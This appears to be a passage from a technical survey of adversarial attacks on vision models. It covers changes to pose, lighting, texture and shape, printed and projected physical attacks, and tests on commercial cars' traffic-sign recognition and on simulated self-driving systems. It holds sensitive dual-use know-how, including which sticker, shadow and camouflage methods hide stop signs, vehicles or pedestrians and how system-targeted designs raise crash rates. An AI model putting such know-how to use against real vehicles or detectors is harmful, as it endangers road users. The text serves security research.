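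Madan and colleagues started from any picture the network classified correctly, including borderline ones, while Zeng and colleagues attacked only pictures classified with high confidence. This difference may help explain why the attacks by Madan and colleagues succeeded so much more often. Poor accuracy alone does not explain it, because the networks Zeng and colleagues attacked were about as inaccurate.

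The moves may also be larger than they seem from the percentages. The cameras stood between 0.5 and 8 units from the object, on any side of it, so each coordinate spans 16 units. If 1.83% refers to that span, the average successful move was about 0.3 units. A sideways move of that size turns the view by about 4 degrees from 4 units away, and by about 16 degrees from 1 unit away. A viewer could still easily recognise the object after either turn, but would probably notice the 16-degree one.

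### Five guesses against five gradient steps

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem of inaccurate networks by using a VGG-16 that classified 98.6% of 3,670 rendered test pictures correctly before any attack. They also compared three gradient attacks with plain guessing, which makes their experiment the most direct test of how much the gradient contributes.

The gradient attacks changed the object's pose and slightly altered the vertices of its mesh, while guessing changed only the pose. For each picture, Jain and colleagues tried five rotations and, if any fooled the network, kept the one that produced the most confident mistake. They drew the rotations either at random or from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range. The table gives the network's accuracy after each attack.

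| How the attack chose the change | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient, Carlini-Wagner | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Gradient, iterated sign method | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient descent | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Five random rotations, up to 17° | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Five random rotations, up to 43° | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Five Halton rotations, up to 17° | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Five Halton rotations, up to 43° | 27.4% | 38.3% |

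Guessing over the wide range did about as much damage as the gradient attacks when the rotations were random, and far more when they came from the Halton sequence. Guessing also took less computation, counting renderings and passes back through the renderer. It needed five renderings to produce one attacked picture, which Jain and colleagues call inefficient, but their gradient attacks ran for five steps, each of which needed both a rendering and a pass back through the renderer.

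The gradient attacks could also turn objects at least as far as the guessing attacks could. Against VGG-16, the sign method took steps of 0.15 radians, so five steps in the same direction would turn an object by 43 degrees, the limit of the wide guessing range. Against ResNet-50, the steps were three times as large, enough for a turn of 129 degrees, but the attack still did less damage than Halton rotations of up to 43 degrees.

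The Halton rotations' large advantage over random ones is harder to explain. Their even spacing avoids wasting guesses on nearly identical poses, but a difference of 31 points on VGG-16 seems too large for that alone. The sequence may also have happened to include poses that these networks classify poorly.

Those weaknesses varied widely between object classes. After random rotations of up to 17 degrees, VGG-16 still classified 96.9% of aeroplanes correctly but only 4% of buses, presumably because the training pictures showed buses in a narrow range of poses. An attack that does well here has mostly found a gap in the training data, and a gap that wide can be found without much searching.

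The experiment also shows that having more parameters to change does not always make an attack stronger. Changing only the vertices, which are very numerous, left VGG-16 between 86% and 90% accurate, while changing only the pose, which takes a few numbers, left it between 54% and 74% accurate. Changing the lighting did not affect the accuracy. Five small steps were evidently far too few to make use of all those vertices. Xiao and colleagues achieved almost complete success by changing vertices, but they used thousands of steps.

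Combining parameters made the attack much more effective in a second experiment, in which Jain and colleagues tested a car detector called SqueezeDet on rendered street scenes. They changed the cars' colour, position, rotation and shape, as well as the weather and foliage. Changing any one of these moved the detector's average precision, a summary of its accuracy, by no more than about a point from its usual 99.4. Changing position and rotation together reduced it to 82, and changing shape as well reduced it to 65.9.

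The 30 people who had recognised nearly all the objects also rated how realistic the changes in the attacked pictures looked, with the original picture alongside. The average rating was 6.35 out of 10, so the changes were only moderately convincing.

### Changing a face instead of a scene

In their experiments with faces, Joshi and colleagues replaced the renderer with a Fader Network, a neural network that edits a photograph according to a few adjustable numbers. The network is differentiable, so the attacker can still use the chain rule. The target was a small classifier that labeled photographs of celebrities as male or female with 99.7% accuracy, and the attacks started from 500 test photographs. Joshi and colleagues compared their gradient search with the most damaging of ten random settings of those numbers.

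| Attributes the attack could change | Accuracy after ten random settings | Accuracy after gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 89% | 52% |
| Age | 96% | 35% |
| Nose shape | 90% | 14% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 89% | 3% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 81% | 1% |

The gradient made a very large difference here, unlike in the rotation experiment. One plausible reason is that a Fader Network changes a face smoothly as its settings vary, so the gradient predicts the effect of a larger change much better than it does for a rotating object, whose edges move across pixels and whose surfaces disappear from view.

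Changing more attributes generally made the attack stronger, but the choice of generator mattered at least as much as the number of attributes. A gradient search over five attributes with a different editing network, AttGAN, left the classifier 70.4% accurate, a much weaker attack than the Fader Network had produced with one attribute. Adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute reduced accuracy to 39.4%. Trying ten random settings of the five attributes was more effective than the gradient search, reducing accuracy to 32.8%.

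#### A weak baseline for comparison

Joshi and colleagues then compared their most successful attribute attack, which left an accuracy of 1%, with attacks on pixels. The pixel attacks could change each colour value by up to the largest change that the attribute attacks made to any value. The Carlini-Wagner attack left an accuracy of 0%, projected gradient descent (PGD) left 26.2%, and the one-step fast gradient sign method left 91.6%. Changing three attributes thus seemed to work better than two of the three standard pixel attacks.

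It almost certainly did not outperform well-tuned versions of those attacks. The limit was 1.74 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, or about 222 levels out of 255. Reducing a photograph's contrast to 74% puts all its values between −0.74 and 0.74, so none of them can differ from the corresponding value in any other photograph by more than 1.74. The pixel attacker could therefore replace every man's photograph with a lower-contrast photograph of a woman, and every woman's with one of a man. A PGD attack that leaves a quarter of the pictures correctly classified under such a limit has searched badly. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every picture, which confirms that the limit was no obstacle.

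The same limit makes even the 0% of little use as a measure of robustness. The comparison still shows that changing a few attributes can fool this classifier on nearly every face, but only if the edited faces still show the original sex. Changing nose shape, age and skin might make the sex of some faces ambiguous to a person as well.

Joshi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, by Engstrom and colleagues, that rotates and shifts the photograph, testing a grid of settings. It needs no renderer or gradient and has only a few parameters, yet it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 41%.

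### Vision-language models under new light and from new angles

Research on these attacks has since moved to models that connect pictures with text. *When Lighting Deceives* relights photographs with three soft lights. The attacker controls 12 numbers, which set each light's horizontal position, vertical position, brightness and radius. Gradients are hard to compute through the relighting model, IC-Light, so the attack uses CMA-ES, as Madan and colleagues did. It tries 20 arrangements of lights in each round for up to 200 rounds, or up to 4,000 relit pictures per photograph. The attack targets four versions of CLIP, and the table compares its results with those from random arrangements of the same lights.

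| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Lights found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

Random lights alone account for about a third to three fifths of the loss in accuracy, depending on the model. The search accounts for the rest, but it requires thousands of pictures.

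The success rate was highest with two lights, although the main experiments used three. The third light may have hurt because the attacker could not switch it off, since each light had to stay at half of full brightness or more. More lights also give the search more combinations to explore in the same number of rounds.

The relit pictures also caused more errors in larger models that were not used in the search. LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about pictures, correctly answered 64% of questions about the original photographs, 50% under random lights and 43% under the lights found by search. For OpenFlamingo the figures were 45%, 40% and 19%, and for one version of BLIP-2 they were 54%, 51% and 33%. All three are open models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than the systems now in wide use.

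These changes may not count as natural. GPT-4o graded the pictures on a four-point scale and gave the originals 3.65 and the attacked ones between 2.11 and 2.17. Pictures relit with random lights scored somewhat better, between 2.24 and 2.56, so most of the loss comes from the relighting itself. IC-Light is a diffusion model, which generates a new picture instead of calculating how light falls on a known surface. It may therefore alter details other than the light, and those alterations could cause some of the models' mistakes.

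Changes of position and viewpoint pose a similar problem, because a single photograph does not show the hidden sides of an object. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from one photograph, generated pictures of the object after a change in three dimensions, and chose changes that misled vision-language models. The pictures misled several such models, even against different backgrounds. Madan and colleagues used a network that generates new views to simulate small camera movements in ImageNet photographs, and found examples that fooled both a ResNet-18 and CLIP. They left out views that the network had blurred.

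### Budget, search or number of parameters?

None of these studies repeated the experiments of Zeng and colleagues with one condition changed at a time, so any estimate of how much each cause contributed to the original gap is rough. Each cause's contribution also seems to differ between shape, pose and light.

The gap for shape was already small. The attack on normals fooled AlexNet on 89% of images, compared with 100% for the attack on pixels. Xiao and colleagues closed that gap, though on other networks, with a much longer search and no fixed limit. Their success also required thousands of vertices, but the attack on normals had even more parameters to adjust, so a lack of parameters cannot explain its lower success rate.

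Pose shows the effect of the budget most clearly. When Jain and colleagues widened the range of rotations from 17 to 43 degrees and kept everything else the same, VGG-16's error rate rose from 17% to 42% with random guesses and from 24% to 73% with Halton guesses. In the Blender example that Zeng and colleagues featured, the cap had turned by about half a degree. If that is typical, their attack hardly moved from its starting point, and its success rate of about 10% in classification mostly reflects small steps and a search that followed estimated gradients. An attack can have few parameters without either of these limitations.

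The results for light are more mixed. A limit of 18 levels excluded all the examples that Liu and colleagues showed, so the limit probably explains much of the low success rates of 14% and 30%. But Jain and colleagues had no success changing the light, and EVA-CLIP still recognised 84% of photographs after a search through thousands of arrangements. Some networks seem to resist broad changes of light, even with a loose limit and a long search.

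The choice of pictures probably also contributed, but these studies cannot show how much, because none of them compared pictures the model classified confidently with borderline ones.

The number of parameters an attacker controls probably affects how visible an attack must be more than whether it can succeed. An attacker with few parameters has to change the picture more, and the earlier limit on pixel changes made such attacks fail. Without that limit, the attacker can turn the object by 40 degrees or darken one side of it. Most of the later successes depend on being allowed such large changes, and they are not evidence that a change of light or pose could be as faint as the pixel changes, which averaged less than one brightness level.

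## What survives outside the computer: simulators, printed objects and real lights

Outside the computer, an attack reaches the network through a camera, which blurs the picture a little, adds noise, compresses the file, and records the object from changing distances and in changing light. A rotated object or a darkened surface should survive this better than a pattern that changes pixels by one intensity level. The evidence mostly supports this, but only indirectly, because none of the studies below attacked the same scenes through pixels and through scene parameters and then photographed both attacks.

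### Printed pixels

Kurakin and colleagues ran three pixel attacks on Inception v3 before printing and photographing the results. Two were the one-step and iterated sign attacks, and the third iterates toward the label the network considers least likely, such as "airplane" for a dog. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 16 levels and was tested on its own random set of 102 images. The destruction rate is the share of images that fooled the network before printing but no longer did in the photograph.

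| Attack | Accuracy, attacked files | Accuracy, photos of attacked prints | Accuracy, photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterated sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label attack was by far the strongest on files but the weakest on photographs, where it lowered accuracy by only 11 points compared with clean prints. The one-step attack lowered it by 43 points. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this difference to the subtler patterns that iterative attacks produce. The network's confidence did not predict which patterns would survive. Printing destroyed 87.5% of the least-likely-label attacks that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence.

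Smaller changes also survived less often. With a limit of 2 levels, the destruction rate of the one-step attack rose to 61.1%. The pixel attack in Zeng and colleagues' experiments was iterated and changed the images by less than one level on average, so its success rate would probably not have stayed near perfect if the images had been printed.

To find out which part of the process destroys the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied each kind of change separately to 1,000 attacked images. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the sign attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterated attacks. Blurring is more harmful than a change of brightness, which leaves the pattern in place, because it averages neighbouring changes that often have opposite signs. Changing light is therefore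 a minor obstacle to a pixel attack compared with the camera's limited sharpness.

### Textures computed for many views

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their images for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the camera part of the computation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an input $x'$ that maximizes

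$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the label the attacker wants and $t$ is a randomly drawn transformation. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the colours close to the original. For a flat image, $t$ might rotate it by up to 22.5 degrees, rescale it and add noise. For a solid object, $x$ is the texture (the pattern of colours on its surface) and $t$ renders the object from a random angle. The attack averages the gradient over a batch of transformations at each step, so a change that helps in only one view adds little to the average.

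In simulation, the classifier gave 1,000 flat images the attacker's chosen label in an average of 96.4% of their transformed versions. For 200 textures on solid objects, the average was 83.4% of views, but the rate varied widely between textures.

Athalye and colleagues then made a turtle and a baseball with a full-colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and recognised it in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31%, and recognised it in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of the same objects every time.

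The gap between these figures and 83.4% does not measure the loss from printing, because the simulated figure is an average over 200 textures, while the two printed textures came from a separate optimization that also allowed for changes in brightness and errors in the printed colours. Comparing the flat images with the solid objects is also not a fair test of pixels against scenes, because the transformations differed and, by Athalye and colleagues' measure, the textures needed colour changes about a hundred times as large.

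### Why real-world attackers use paint

Repainting a surface point by point gives an attacker nearly the freedom of a pixel attack. For a fixed pose and fixed light, Athalye and colleagues write the rendered image as

$$Mx + b$$

where $x$ holds the colours of the texture, $M$ gives the contribution of each texture point to each pixel, and $b$ is the background. Each pixel on the object depends on only a few neighbouring texture points. A texture of 512 by 512 points has 786,432 colour values, more than the 602,112 in a 448-by-448 image.

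Paint is also convenient, because an attacker can apply it once and leave. A lamp needs power and a clear line to the object, and a new shape needs a workshop. Freedom and convenience together probably explain why most attacks on real objects change the texture.

Some of that freedom disappears when the object moves, because $M$ changes with every pose and one texture has to work in all of them. Distance also removes fine detail. Suppose a car door has a checkerboard of tiny squares, alternately 10 levels brighter and 10 levels darker. A nearby camera records each square in its own pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two bright and two dark squares, so the pattern vanishes. Squares 16 times as wide would still be visible.

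In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore penalised colour differences between neighbouring points when they designed a camouflage for cars. Without the penalty, the camouflage's success rate against a group of convolutional networks fell from 82% to 68%, even in a simulator.

### Practical limits on colour and shape

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) examined how much success an attacker gives up by making an attack easier to build. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, they tried to hide vehicles in simulated aerial photographs from three object detectors, which are networks that locate and name objects. They designed each change in a differentiable renderer, then tested it there and in Blender, which produces more realistic pictures. Their score is the number of vehicles the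 change hid, minus any it revealed, as a share of the vehicles detected before the change.

| Change to the vehicle | Differentiable renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Any texture | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Texture in blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Any texture, but windows and some other parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks in a few colours chosen by the attack, same parts clear | 68.4% | 42.2% |
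| Blocks in five fixed colours, same parts clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Shape only | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Shape, plus blocks in five fixed colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Large blocks barely weakened the attack in the first renderer, although they reduced the texture from 786,432 numbers to 3,072. This is probably because finer detail would not have shown up in the study's aerial photographs anyway. At their resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers only about 500 pixels.

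Leaving the windows clear lowered the attack's success by 20 points, and using the five fixed colours, taken from typical backgrounds, lowered it far more. But in Blender the fixed colours worked as well as colours chosen by the attack. Random blocks also worked much better in Blender than in the first renderer, which suggests that colour alone hid many of the vehicles. The detectors had been trained on images from the first renderer, and Blender's different look may have made vehicles in background colours easier to miss.

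Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing only the shape is less effective than changing the texture. This was true in the first renderer, but in Blender the shape attack had the highest score. Its score fell 11 points between renderers, compared with 26 for the free texture. However, the shape has to change a great deal, which the researchers consider impractical. Adding paint in five colours allowed deformations half as large, by the study's measure, with nearly the same success. The study directly compares two kinds of scene change, but it includes neither a pixel attack nor a real vehicle.

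### From the optimizer to a realistic simulator

Researchers often design a pattern outside the simulator and paste it onto the finished pictures, so the simulated light and shadows do not affect it. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, give an example of a pattern that stops working once it is part of the scene. They built UNDREAM to optimize textures inside the simulator. With no limit on the colours, these textures reduced the classification accuracy of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 100% to 9.5%, and its average precision in detection from 100% to 6.9%. Realistic rendering evidently does not protect a detector when the attacker accounts for the rendering while optimizing the texture.

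For ALLUDE, which came a year later, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and search method, and optimized a texture for each. In 14 cases the detector missed even the unaltered object. Of the other 86 attacks, 40 succeeded, or 46.5%. Success depended most on the object. All 8 attacks on traffic lights worked, compared with 1 of 10 on pedestrians and none of 10 on fire hydrants, which detectors probably recognise mainly by their outline.

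The camera path had the second-largest effect. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera and in 20% when the camera flew over the scene. More movement did not always make attacks harder, since they succeeded in 65% of cases when the camera orbited close to the object and in only 41% when it was fixed in front of it. Weather had no clear effect, but each texture was tested only in the weather it had been optimized for.

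Because a painted car can't change its texture when it starts to rain, Phute and colleagues also tested finished textures under other conditions. The table shows DETR's average precision on the car in percent, where 100 means reliable detection and 0 means the car was hidden. RAUCA and FCA are earlier car camouflages by other researchers. The first three columns are from tests with a fixed camera, and the last three are from tests at clear noon.

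| Texture | Noon | Dusk | Night | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Random | 100 | 10 | 0 | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| RAUCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| FCA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| ALLUDE's own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 76 | 95 |

The random texture is a baseline for judging whether optimization helped. At night it hid the car completely, so the zeros in that column cannot show whether the optimized textures were any better. At noon it hid nothing, so the success of RAUCA and of ALLUDE's own texture there came from optimization. Once the camera moved, ALLUDE's texture did no better than the random one on any of the three paths, and slightly worse on two. RAUCA kept some advantage, mainly in the wide orbit. The table covers only texture attacks, so it cannot show how well changes to lighting or pixels would have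 worked on the same paths.

### From the simulator to a real object

Two recent studies each tested an attack both in a simulator and on a real object. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrapped a 1:18 scale model car in printed film. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 squares of insulating material inside a jacket, where they appear black to a thermal camera. They optimized only the position and angle of each square, 108 numbers in all. Eight volunteers then turned on the spot in front of the camera in ordinary clothes, in a jacket with randomly placed squares, and in the optimized jacket.

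| Attack | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Car camouflage, detectors used to design it | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Car camouflage, convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Car camouflage, vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Jacket, optimized squares | 86.4% | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors |
| Jacket, random squares | 38.2% | 26.5% indoors, 23.0% outdoors |
| Ordinary clothes | 4.7% | 7.1% indoors, 8.4% outdoors |

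The optimized attacks lost between 6 and 11 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones. A small model car also only roughly approximates a full-sized one, which has different reflections and surroundings.

With the jackets, random squares lost even more effectiveness between simulation and reality than optimized ones. The optimized layout's advantage over the random one was 48 points in simulation and 54 in reality, so the benefit of optimizing the layout carried over, but the squares worked less well in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the success rate was lower outdoors partly because, above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulating squares are nearly as warm as the body and fade from the image.

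In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, researchers changed the texture and shape of 20 objects, 3D-printed them, and filmed them with a phone against three backgrounds. The network the attack was designed for gave the intended wrong label in 76% to 92% of frames, and other networks did so in 21% to 90%. Changing only the background shifted one network's rate by 15 percentage points. In the study's simulations, a stronger penalty on unnatural changes lowered the success rate.

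Changes in light seem to weaken painted attacks only slightly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), altered traffic signs fooled detectors 83.3% of the time overall in outdoor tests under sun, under cloud and at night, even though the sunlit scene was more than 200 times as bright as the night one. None of these four studies tested a pixel attack or a lighting attack under the same conditions.

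### Real shadows and projected light

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on road-sign classifiers that uses a triangular shadow. The attack chooses only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners and reduces the lightness inside to 43%, the average in a collection of photographs of real shadows. It uses a gradient-free search because each pixel is either inside or outside the triangle, which made estimated gradients unreliable. In simulation, the shadow fooled the classifiers on 98.2% of American signs and 90.5% of German ones.

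They then used a piece of cardboard in sunlight to cast a real shadow on a speed limit 25 sign, and moved a camera toward the sign. The network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, and in 96% of them classified it as a speed limit 35 sign. In indoor tests with a flashlight, error rates for four signs ranged from 95% to 100%.

The shadows appeared to work as well on real signs as in the computer, but the real tests may overstate their success. 220 frames of one sign are closer to a single trial than to 220 separate trials. The tests also began with shadows that the search had found for those particular signs, so they probably leave out signs on which no shadow works.

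The shadow attack still works through a camera because the shadow is large and dark. When Zhong and colleagues simulated a faint shadow that left 70% of the lightness, the success rates fell to 73% and 67%. The attack therefore needs one strong light source and would work poorly under an overcast sky or several lamps. It also depends on the time of day. In a simulation with a fixed card and a moving sun, the attack on each of eight signs lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

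Attacks that add light have had similar results. The attack in *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, 2022) succeeded 97.6% of the time on digital images, 100% with a real projector indoors and 82.1% outdoors, where daylight presumably weakens the projected colour. In *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), coloured reflected light succeeded on 83.5% of 103 outdoor samples of street signs, compared with 77.4% for an earlier laser-beam attack. In *RFLA* (2023), sunlight or a flashlight reflected onto printed pictures fooled three networks more than 80% of the time, in tests using 48 photographs for each light source.

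These lights are strong, and the successful printed patterns were coarse, because, as *SPAA* (2020) explains, sensor noise, lens distortion and the camera's own processing easily spoil subtle changes. A strong light can still be invisible to people. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents a near-infrared display that a camera records, and reports high success rates against 12 traffic-sign models at distances of up to 20 metres. It proposes several defences, including a filter that blocks near-infrared light.

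Few of the tests show how much searching for a good light pattern helped. *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols, 2018) is an early exception. Light patterns found by an evolutionary search lowered the probability of the correct class from 98% to 22% for flat targets and from 89% to 43% for solid ones. Simple patterns worked nearly as well. Light disrupted the classification of six of the ten kinds of object tested.

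Digital results can also be a poor guide to which network will fail in reality. Zhao and colleagues attacked versions of CLIP with a coloured triangle of light, which they produced physically with a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout. On digital images, OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable, with an accuracy of 11%, and EVA-CLIP the least, with 36%. In the videos of real objects, EVA-CLIP was among the models fooled in the most frames, while OpenAI's CLIP was fooled in fewer. The videos lasted only 5 to 7 seconds each and covered few objects, so the reversal may be chance.

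Zhao and colleagues compare several lighting attacks under one protocol, though only on digital images and without including a pixel attack. The shadow attack, which was very effective on small road-sign classifiers, lowered the accuracy of the CLIP models by only 3 to 16 points. An attack that imitates natural light lowered it by at most 3 points, while the coloured triangle lowered it by 62 to 82. The difference between two lighting attacks can therefore be larger than any of the losses measured between simulation and reality.

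### What a direct comparison would need

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes the main obstacle, which is that real-world attacks have to withstand changes of light, pose and distance, and so are often conspicuous. Digital attacks usually limit pixel changes so that people will not notice them. It is therefore not fair to compare a printed pattern of at most 16 levels with a shadow that removes more than half the lightness.

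A projector aimed at a matte object would allow something close to a fair test of lighting attacks against pixel attacks. In one condition, the attacker could set every projected dot separately, which is nearly a pixel attack, except that the projector can hardly brighten dark paint. In another, the same projector would imitate one or two movable lamps, and in a third it would show random patterns of equal strength. The object, camera, network and number of search steps would stay the same, and both attacks would have to work over the same range of camera positions. The experimenters would measure the change in the photographs, because the camera may remove part of what the computer added.

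Researchers would also have to photograph every object, including those on which the attack failed in simulation. Otherwise the real-world success rate would cover only the easy cases. Shape and material would need a similar test with two sets of printed objects, one repainted point by point and the other reshaped or made of a different material.

Such a test would need about 290 objects per attack to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 80% and 70%, if each attack had its own set of objects. Using the same objects for both attacks would usually reduce that number, but extra frames of the same object would help little.

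## Does lower success make the threat smaller?

A success rate doesn't measure how many people could carry out an attack, how many would want to, or what happens after the network makes its mistake. Two arguments based on the same low success rates for changes of light and material reach opposite conclusions.

The first runs as follows:

1. Changes of light and material fool a network less often than pixel changes do, even when the attacker knows everything about the network.
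2. Real cameras, weather and movement lower the rate further.
3. A car or a security system contains more than a network, and its other parts make up for many of the network's mistakes.
4. Attacks through the scene are therefore a smaller threat than attacks on pixels.

The second argument leaves success rates aside:

1. A pixel attacker needs access to the image data, while a change of scene enters through the camera.
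2. A shadow or a turned object looks ordinary, so nobody removes it.
3. The change stays in place as the camera moves, so it can cause the same mistake from many views.
4. It can happen with no attacker at all.
5. Attacks through the scene are therefore the greater danger.

Zeng and colleagues put the second conclusion cautiously. They write that changes in 3D properties "arguably pose a more serious concern" and that they "suspect" such examples are more physically plausible. Their experiments measured success and visibility, which bear on the first argument. The second argument motivated their work, but they did not test it.

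The first premise of the first argument holds under the tight pixel limit of the original comparison, but less reliably once an attacker is allowed to turn an object by 40 degrees. The second premise is true but gives the conclusion little support, because a camera also destroys fine pixel patterns. It favours pixel attacks only if the attacker has the access needed to bypass the camera. The third premise needs to be tested on complete systems, and two studies by largely the same researchers do this.

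### Stickers on signs, tested on commercial cars

Many new cars read traffic signs through a camera behind the windscreen and show them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this function on four car models from popular US brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. The cars' software is secret, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two public detectors, then checked whether it also worked on the cars.

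One of the cars could read stop signs and speed limits, and each of the others could read only one. That gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations to test, and the researchers drove toward the sign three times for each combination. The sticker never had any effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The same attacks averaged 51.6% in the original papers, which tried them on unfamiliar academic models.

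Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. One came from the attack with the lowest published success rate, 18.9%, while the attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car.

The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a sticker without testing it. An attacker who rented the same model of car and tried all six stickers would find that one of the five functions was vulnerable, and could then attack it reliably. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that printed signs made without knowledge of a car's recognition model consistently fooled its commercial system in real driving.

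The low success rate may be partly due to cars storing the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. A sticker therefore has to hide a sign for the whole time the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

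Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and remembers the sign once it has recognised it. A sticker that hides the sign on 90% of those chances keeps it hidden for the whole approach only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. A fake sign that the car recognises on only 10% of its chances is recognised at least once in 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of earlier hiding attacks with this memory included, some rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

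The test conditions may have made it harder to hide a sign than it would be on a road. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 miles per hour they would take 4.5 seconds, and the camera would record about a fifth as many frames. The study tested only stickers, so it gives no success rate for a shadow or a lamp, although the memory would hinder any attack that tries to hide a sign.

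### Does a missed sign lead to a missed stop?

In the cars above, a driver can still see a sign that the software misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied the harder case of a car that drives itself. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often each of four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and made its detector miss the sign at the recorded rates.

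The simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, although the strongest attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time. The attacks worked mainly from far away, where the car did not yet have to brake. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors recognised the attacked sign 90.4% of the time.

A second safeguard is the tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame. With one common setting, the tracker drops an object only after the detector misses it in six consecutive frames. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance of six misses in a row is $0.6^6$, or about 5%. With a 95% chance per frame, it is about 74%.

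The researchers then designed new stickers for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. The share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70% on average, and to 100% in some settings. They also tested a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Even with the original design, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and with the new design in 82%. The other parts of the driving system therefore protected well against stickers designed to fool a detector in general, but poorly against stickers designed for the system.

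The simulation probably overstated how well the tracker would work against a change of light. It dropped detections at random, one frame at a time, but real mistakes tend to come in runs because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A shadow that hides a sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a lamp would hide the sign throughout 60% of approaches and never during the others. The average miss rate per frame would still be 60%, but the chance of six misses in a row would rise from 5% to 60%. This supports the second argument's premise about persistence, provided that the mistake does persist, but in the experiments with rendered objects described earlier, light computed for one view fooled the network in only 29% of other views.

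### A worked example of access

Suppose that one would-be attacker in 1,000 can alter the image data and that one in 10 can alter the light. Both numbers are invented. The chance that an attacker succeeds overall is

$$\text{chance of access} \times \text{success rate with access}$$

On ResNet-34, pixel attacks succeeded 99.57% of the time and lighting attacks 14.16%. Under the assumptions used here, the pixel attack succeeds overall about 0.1% of the time and the lighting attack about 1.4%, or 14 times as often. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

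| Assumption | Pixel attack | Lighting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access for 1 in 1,000 (pixels) and 1 in 10 (light) | 0.10% | 1.42% |
| Pixel access rises to 1 in 50 | 1.99% | 1.42% |
| Light access falls to 1 in 200 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| The attacker supplies the picture | 99.57% | 14.16% |
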